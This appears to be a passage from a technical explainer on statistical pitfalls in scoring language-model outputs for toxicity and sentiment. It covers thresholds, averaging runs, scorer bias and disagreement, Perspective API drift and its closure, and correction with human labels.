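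An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate safety classifiers it tested, but their probabilities were less reliable than a competitor's. For some classifiers, the choice of threshold has little effect. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one that reasons before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would change almost none of its verdicts, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because it happens only because so few scores fall in between.

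### Thresholds for texts and thresholds for means

A threshold that works for single texts can be wrong for per-prompt means. If toxicity scores are calibrated, a text that scores above 0.5 is more likely toxic than not, and a prompt's mean score over many runs estimates the share of its answers that are toxic. A threshold of 0.5 on the mean therefore flags only prompts that get toxic answers more than about half the time. A prompt that gets a toxic answer in one of every five runs has a mean of about 0.2 and is not flagged. An operator who would accept toxic answers in at most 5% of runs needs a threshold near 0.05 for the mean and scores that are well calibrated at the low end. If harmless answers typically score 0.08, that threshold will flag every prompt.

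The difference is just as large for sentiment. In the earlier example, the true means of 1,000 prompts average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answers to each prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 8.5% of single answers score at or below *BOLD*'s cut-off of −0.5. A prompt with a true mean that low would be seven standard deviations below the average, so applying the cut-off to accurate means would flag nothing.

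The result also depends on whether an evaluator averages the scores and then applies a threshold, or first labels each answer as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) and then averages the labels. Suppose that prompt A gets four answers scoring +0.1 and one scoring −0.9, while prompt B gets three scoring −0.1, one scoring +0.6 and one scoring +0.7. The average score is −0.1 for A and +0.2 for B. If scores above 0 are labelled positive and scores below 0 negative, the average label is +0.6 for A and −0.2 for B, so the two methods rank the prompts in opposite orders.

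| Method | Prompt A | Prompt B | Flagged as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | −0.10 | +0.20 | A |
| Label at ±0.05, then average | +0.60 | −0.20 | B |
| Label at ±0.5, then average | −0.20 | +0.40 | A |

Labelling each answer at ±0.05 before averaging reverses both verdicts, because a mildly positive answer then counts as much as a scathing one. Labelling at ±0.5 reverses them again, because it ignores the mild answers. These results don't come from noise, so more runs with the same mix of scores would not change them. Averaging the scores suits an evaluator who cares how strong the language is. For one who wants to know how often answers are negative, averaging labels is a better fit, provided the cut-off for a negative answer makes sense.

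### Averaging over every threshold

Huang and colleagues wanted a measure of bias that did not depend on a threshold, since users may choose their own. For two prompts and a threshold τ, they take the difference between the shares of texts that score above τ. They then average the size of this difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of scores:

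W₁ = average over τ of |P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ)|

where S and S′ are the scores of texts from the two prompts. For their 1,000 continuations about a baker and 1,000 about an accountant, the distance was 0.13. The share of texts classified as positive therefore differed by 13 percentage points on average, over all possible thresholds.

At any particular threshold, the difference between two prompts in the share of texts counted as positive could be zero or much larger than the distance between their scores. If every text from one prompt scored 0.60 and every text from another scored 0.73, the distance would be 0.13. All the texts from both prompts would count as positive at a threshold of 0.5, but only those from the second prompt would at 0.65.

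The distance also does not show which prompt has the lower scores, or whether either has a problem. Two prompts that always get equally hostile answers have a distance of zero. Someone who needs a yes-or-no decision still has to choose a threshold for the distance. Huang and colleagues, for example, define a model as fair if the distance stays below a chosen value ε.

With few runs, chance alone produces a large distance between two prompts' scores. If both prompts have the same true distribution of scores, spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected distance between two samples is about 0.014 with 1,000 runs each but 0.18 with five. With five runs each, two prompts identical in tone could easily show a larger distance than the one between the baker and the accountant.

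### Reporting a range of thresholds

An evaluator can report the share flagged at each of several thresholds instead of combining all thresholds into one number. The stored scores are enough to do this without new runs. For the 1,000 prompts in the sentiment example, the results would be as follows.

| Flag below | Single answers | Prompts, 5 runs | Prompts, 25 runs | Prompts, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
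| −0.10 | 27.8% | 11.0% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| −0.05 | 31.2% | 15.4% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 34.7% | 20.7% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| +0.05 | 38.4% | 27.0% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| +0.10 | 42.2% | 34.2% | 24.0% | 15.9% |

Moving the threshold from −0.05 to +0.05 increases the share of single answers flagged by less than a quarter, but the share of prompts whose true mean is below the threshold grows more than tenfold. The true means lie close together, so a small change in the threshold passes many of them. When scores are averaged over five runs, noise obscures this effect, and the share of prompts flagged less than doubles.

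*BEAVER* (2025) varies the Detoxify score above which a text counts as toxic, and counts how many of 318 prompts are risky at each threshold. It calculates limits on the probability that a model will produce a forbidden output instead of sampling answers, so run-to-run noise doesn't affect the counts.

| Model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
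| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |

Llama has the fewest risky prompts at every threshold. Gemma has more than Qwen at the first three thresholds but only three fewer at 0.8. An evaluator who reported only one threshold could not have shown which of these comparisons holds at the others.

The number of flagged texts changes fairly little with the threshold, perhaps because Detoxify gives few texts a score in the middle of the scale. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that Detoxify gives very different toxic texts almost identical scores close to 1. Raising the threshold as far as 0.99 would therefore not separate the worst texts from the merely rude ones.

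A sweep over thresholds makes it easy to pick the one that favours a particular model, so the evaluator should name the main threshold before looking at the results and use the others as a check. The report should state the scale, whether a score equal to the threshold counts, and whether the threshold applies to texts or to means. For sentiment, it helps to give the share of scores that are exactly zero. Moving the threshold also changes each prompt's margin, and therefore how many runs are needed to decide reliably whether to flag it.

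## Errors that averaging does not remove

Even with a sensible threshold and plenty of runs, flags will be wrong if the scores are consistently too high or too low. The average amount by which a scorer's results differ from the value the evaluator wants is its bias. For an average over n independent runs,

mean squared error = bias² + σ²/n

More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose human readers would rate a prompt's answers −0.05 for sentiment on average, but the scorer rates them 0.10 too high. The true mean of the scores is then +0.05, and the prompt passes although readers find its answers slightly negative. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, averaging 100 independent runs reduces the standard error to 0.05 but leaves the scorer's 0.10 error unchanged.

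| Runs | Standard error | Typical distance from the readers' average | 95% interval contains the readers' average | Flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 95% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 93% | 41% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 83% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 48% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With more runs, the estimate gets closer to the readers' average, but the flag becomes less likely to be correct because the estimate converges to a value on the wrong side of zero. After 25 runs, the variance of the estimate equals its squared bias, so further runs could at most halve the mean squared error.

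### Scorers that disagree about the same texts

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested how the choice of scorer and settings affects measurements of social bias. They used GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but researchers still use several of the scorers. After the models continued prompts about different groups, the team scored each prompt together with its continuation and divided one group's average score by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

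With 20 GPT-2 continuations of each *BOLD* prompt, VADER gave a female-to-male sentiment ratio of 1.03, slightly more positive for women. A second tool, built on the language model DistilBERT, gave 0.94, slightly less positive for women. The paper does not clearly identify the second tool, because the footnote links to a model trained to answer reading-comprehension questions.

The toxicity results for GPT-3 differ much more between tools. On *BOLD* prompts, Detoxify rated the texts about women as more toxic than those about men, with female-to-male ratios of 1.60 to 1.83 depending on temperature and text length. Perspective rated them as less toxic, with ratios of 0.83 to 0.85. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the tools disagreed in the same direction at both temperatures tested. On a second set of prompts, made from simple sentence templates, both tools gave ratios above 1, so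 testing only those prompts would not have revealed the disagreement.

A high score also does not show whom a text insults. Detoxify gave a score of 0.98 to a continuation in which a bride is the victim of a violent crime. The text is disturbing, but it does not disparage women.

*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) compared four classifiers' judgments of the same answers from five language models. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, Perspective and a hate-speech classifier called ToxiGen-RoBERTa had a kappa of 0.33. Most other pairs were below 0.2, and many were close to zero.

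Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because one of the classifiers detects refusals and another detects whether a model carried out a harmful request. Kappa can also be low when two classifiers agree on nearly every text, but for someone who has to act on the flagged texts, agreement on which texts to flag matters more than overall agreement. If two classifiers each flagged 20 texts out of 1,000 and had a kappa of 0.33, they would agree on about 97% of the texts but have only about seven flagged texts in common.

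### Settings that reverse a comparison

Akyürek and colleagues also varied the number of tokens that GPT-2 added to each prompt. These are the female-to-male toxicity ratios from Detoxify.

| Prompts | 10 tokens | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BOLD* | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Sentence templates | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

With *BOLD*, a researcher would report almost no difference at 10 tokens but a large one at 50. At 10 tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed the comparison, so that the texts about men scored as more toxic. The ratio between texts about Sikhism and Hinduism fell from 18 at 10 tokens to 3.8 at 40.

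The ratio for Hispanic and Latino Americans compared with European Americans also depended on how many continuations the researchers kept. It was 1.32 when they kept only the most toxic of the 20 continuations of each prompt, and 1.05 when they kept the ten most toxic. A report that gives only one of these figures can mislead, even though neither is an error.

Akyürek and colleagues reported no standard errors or confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real. The gap between 1.03 and 0.94, for example, might disappear with new texts. Ratios are especially unstable when the group in the denominator has very low scores. If 200 texts about one religion averaged 0.002, one more text scoring 0.9 would more than triple that average and cut a ratio of 18 to below 6. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not remove the disagreement between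 Detoxify and Perspective scores.

### The same texts scored at a later date

A text's score may change if the provider retrains the classifier, and scoring the text repeatedly on one day will not reveal this. Pozzobon and colleagues measured this drift by using Perspective in February 2023 to rescore the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts, which it had already scored by September 2020.

The number of prompts scoring above the unchanged threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Run-to-run noise would have moved far more prompts up across the threshold, because most prompts started below it.

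Many of the prompts that stopped counting as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex". The newer version of the scorer may therefore have corrected some earlier mistakes, but old and new results are as hard to compare as they would be if the scorer had got worse.

In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored answers of all 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. The toxic fraction of text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, and the model rose from 35th place to 23rd. text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its toxic fraction stayed at 0.101, because other models' scores had improved. The least toxic models were hardly affected.

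Rescoring only some of the texts causes a different error. Researchers often scored new continuations but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts. Their "toxic" group then included thousands of prompts that the current version rated as non-toxic, which made models look less toxic on that group than they would with fresh labels.

Drift can also be mistaken for progress. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its texts a few months after publication. A developer who compared a new method with the published 33.2% could have reported a gain of almost ten points even if the new method was no better than UDDIA.

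### What researchers used Perspective for

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. It was free, fast and easy to use, and by 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other toxicity classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
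| Measurement of online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

If a developer removes everything Perspective flags from a model's training data, the model learns to avoid similar text, including text that is harmless. If an evaluator also tests the model with Perspective, the model does well and the test cannot reveal the classifier's mistakes.

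Hartmann and colleagues also dispute the common reading of a Perspective score as the share of readers who would find a text toxic. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, the scores are normalised against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. Real collections usually contain far fewer toxic texts. If a share π of the texts is toxic, and toxic and harmless texts otherwise score as they did in the balanced data, a score s corresponds to a probability of

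sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

When 5% of texts are toxic, a text scoring 0.5 has a 5% chance of being toxic, and a text needs a score of 0.95 to have a 50% chance. If so, a threshold of 0.5 would produce many false alarms in a benchmark where toxic answers are rare, and the average score would be well above the share of answers that are toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its published documentation does not mention. If so, a long answer that turned abusive near the end could pass on every run.

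Jigsaw handled access requests only until February 2026, ahead of the tool's closure at the end of the year. It says it is closing the tool because there is now less demand for standalone tools of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one.

### Bias on identity terms, dialect and the word "you"

Jigsaw found in its own early tests that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues list later studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Perspective scored some abusive text too low, giving a Hindi insult 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97, and it missed much hate speech that relied on background knowledge.

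Errors triggered by identity terms do not average out over repeated runs of one prompt. If a prompt asks for advice for a gay teenager, nearly every answer will mention the identity term, so the scorer will make the same mistake nearly every time. Comparing that prompt with a similar one about a straight teenager would then show a difference caused by the scorer, and extra runs would make that difference look more certain.

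Profanity has a similar effect. Detoxify's documentation warns that the model scores swearing as toxic regardless of tone or intent. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* reports that Detoxify gave a score of 0.9956 to a generated sentence that merely complains, with one swear word, that something is not live television.

Language models used as judges have biases of their own. Yue found that Claude Haiku 5.5 tends to mistake addressing someone directly for toxicity. Among news comments that crowd workers had called non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called a comment toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not when it recommended that "they" read it.

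This bias explains most of the false trend in Haiku's labels toward more toxicity deeper in a conversation, because people address each other more often in deeper replies. On a sample of about 60,000 comments, Haiku's trend differed from the crowd's by 1.19 percentage points per level of reply. Relabeling the sample with Haiku changed 2.4% of its flags but moved the trend by only 0.02 points. Averaging many runs could therefore have removed almost none of the error, whereas replacing "you" with third-person words removed about two thirds of it.

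Yue found the same bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages but not in conversations between people and chatbots. A judge therefore may not overrate every chatbot answer that says "you", and an evaluator can check by rewriting a few answers in the same way.

### Replacements are not interchangeable

Researchers already use alternatives such as Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service and general language models. These tools' scores and thresholds do not match Perspective's or one another's.

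*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with chatbots, counts a message as toxic if Detoxify scores it above 0.1. Yue used 0.6 for the same classifier. *ShareChat* also used OpenAI's moderation service, which flags texts itself. The two methods gave substantially different toxicity rates for the same messages.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of online communities for romance games, compared scorers with human labels. Perspective achieved its best F1 score at a threshold of 0.28 for posts on the Chinese network Weibo and 0.20 for posts on Reddit, both far below the usual 0.5.

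| Scorer | Toxic Weibo posts found | Weibo flags that were correct | Toxic Reddit posts found | Reddit flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, best threshold | 58% | 37% | 39% | 25% |
| OpenAI moderation | 12% | 41% | 6% | 17% |

By these figures, a researcher who switched from Perspective to OpenAI's service would see about four fifths fewer flagged posts on both sites, even if nobody's behaviour had changed. OpenAI's service had higher overall accuracy (89% against 85% on Weibo), but only because most posts are harmless and it flagged few of them. Its flag also covers other categories, such as self-harm, so part of the mismatch comes from a different definition of what to flag.

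*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, rejected Perspective because its scores do not measure severity, and instead had a language model rate severity from 1 to 5. Ratings from GPT-4.1 nano correlated with human ratings at 0.77, and those from the smaller Gemma 3 at 0.72. The study used Gemma 3 because GPT-4.1 nano cost nearly ten times as much. It then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a rating of 3 becomes 50. That score means moderate severity and is not equivalent to a Perspective score of 0.50. The correlations would be the same if every model rating were one point too high, so they cannot be used to choose a threshold.

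Hartmann and colleagues found that none of the existing classifiers combines a fixed, citable version with a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's concept of toxicity, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name users request. Anyone can download the weights of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but the user supplies the definition of harmful content in the prompt, so two evaluators with different prompts are using different scorers.

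### Remedies and their limits

Human labels on a random subsample can correct an average. If the scorer has rated every text and people have rated some of them, the corrected estimate is

average score of all texts + average of (human rating − score) over the labelled texts

The corrected estimate is unbiased whatever the scorer's errors, if the sample is random and the human ratings are what the evaluator wants to measure. But a poor scorer adds noise. In Yue's sample, Haiku flagged 65% of the comments that the crowd called toxic and 19% of the rest. With 500 labelled comments, the corrected toxic share would have a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for an estimate from the human labels alone. Refined methods such as PPI++ avoid this added noise by giving a poor scorer less weight.

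The correction applies only to the average, and 500 labels spread over 1,000 prompts are too few to show which prompts the scorer misjudges. Yue proves that even a scorer that agrees closely with people, with a kappa of 0.9, could show anything from a clear fall to a clear rise in toxicity with reply depth, because its few errors could all lie in the same part of the conversation. A standard correction for known error rates assumes that errors are equally common throughout the conversation, and it made Haiku's false trend more than twice as steep.

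Human ratings also depend on what the raters see. Crowd workers who saw only the replies in one set called 7.2% of them toxic, while other raters who also saw the comments being answered called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. Anyone evaluating a chatbot therefore has to decide whether raters should see the user's prompt.

A second scorer is cheaper than human labels and can reveal a problem, as comparing Detoxify with Perspective did for GPT-3. Agreement between two scorers is weaker evidence that there is no problem, since tools that learned from similar data can make the same mistakes. Averaging their scores also averages their biases, so if one scores texts 0.10 too high and the other 0.06 too high, the average is 0.08 too high.

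Keeping the same version of a downloadable classifier prevents drift but preserves that version's biases. The classifier also becomes outdated as people invent new insults and coded terms, so evaluators sometimes have to replace it. They can rescore everything with the new classifier only if they have stored the texts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the texts with their scores and scoring date, and rescoring earlier models' texts before comparing those models with a new one. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest that the operator rescore a control set of texts each time. If the control scores have changed, all the earlier models' texts need rescoring.

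After Perspective closes, researchers will have to rescore texts with another tool. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts*, and released the scores with identifiers that match them to the original texts. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's last ones, but the archive cannot show how Perspective would have scored a future model's answers. It also does not recover earlier versions of Perspective, so a toxicity figure from 2021 will stay hard to interpret unless the researchers who reported it kept the texts.
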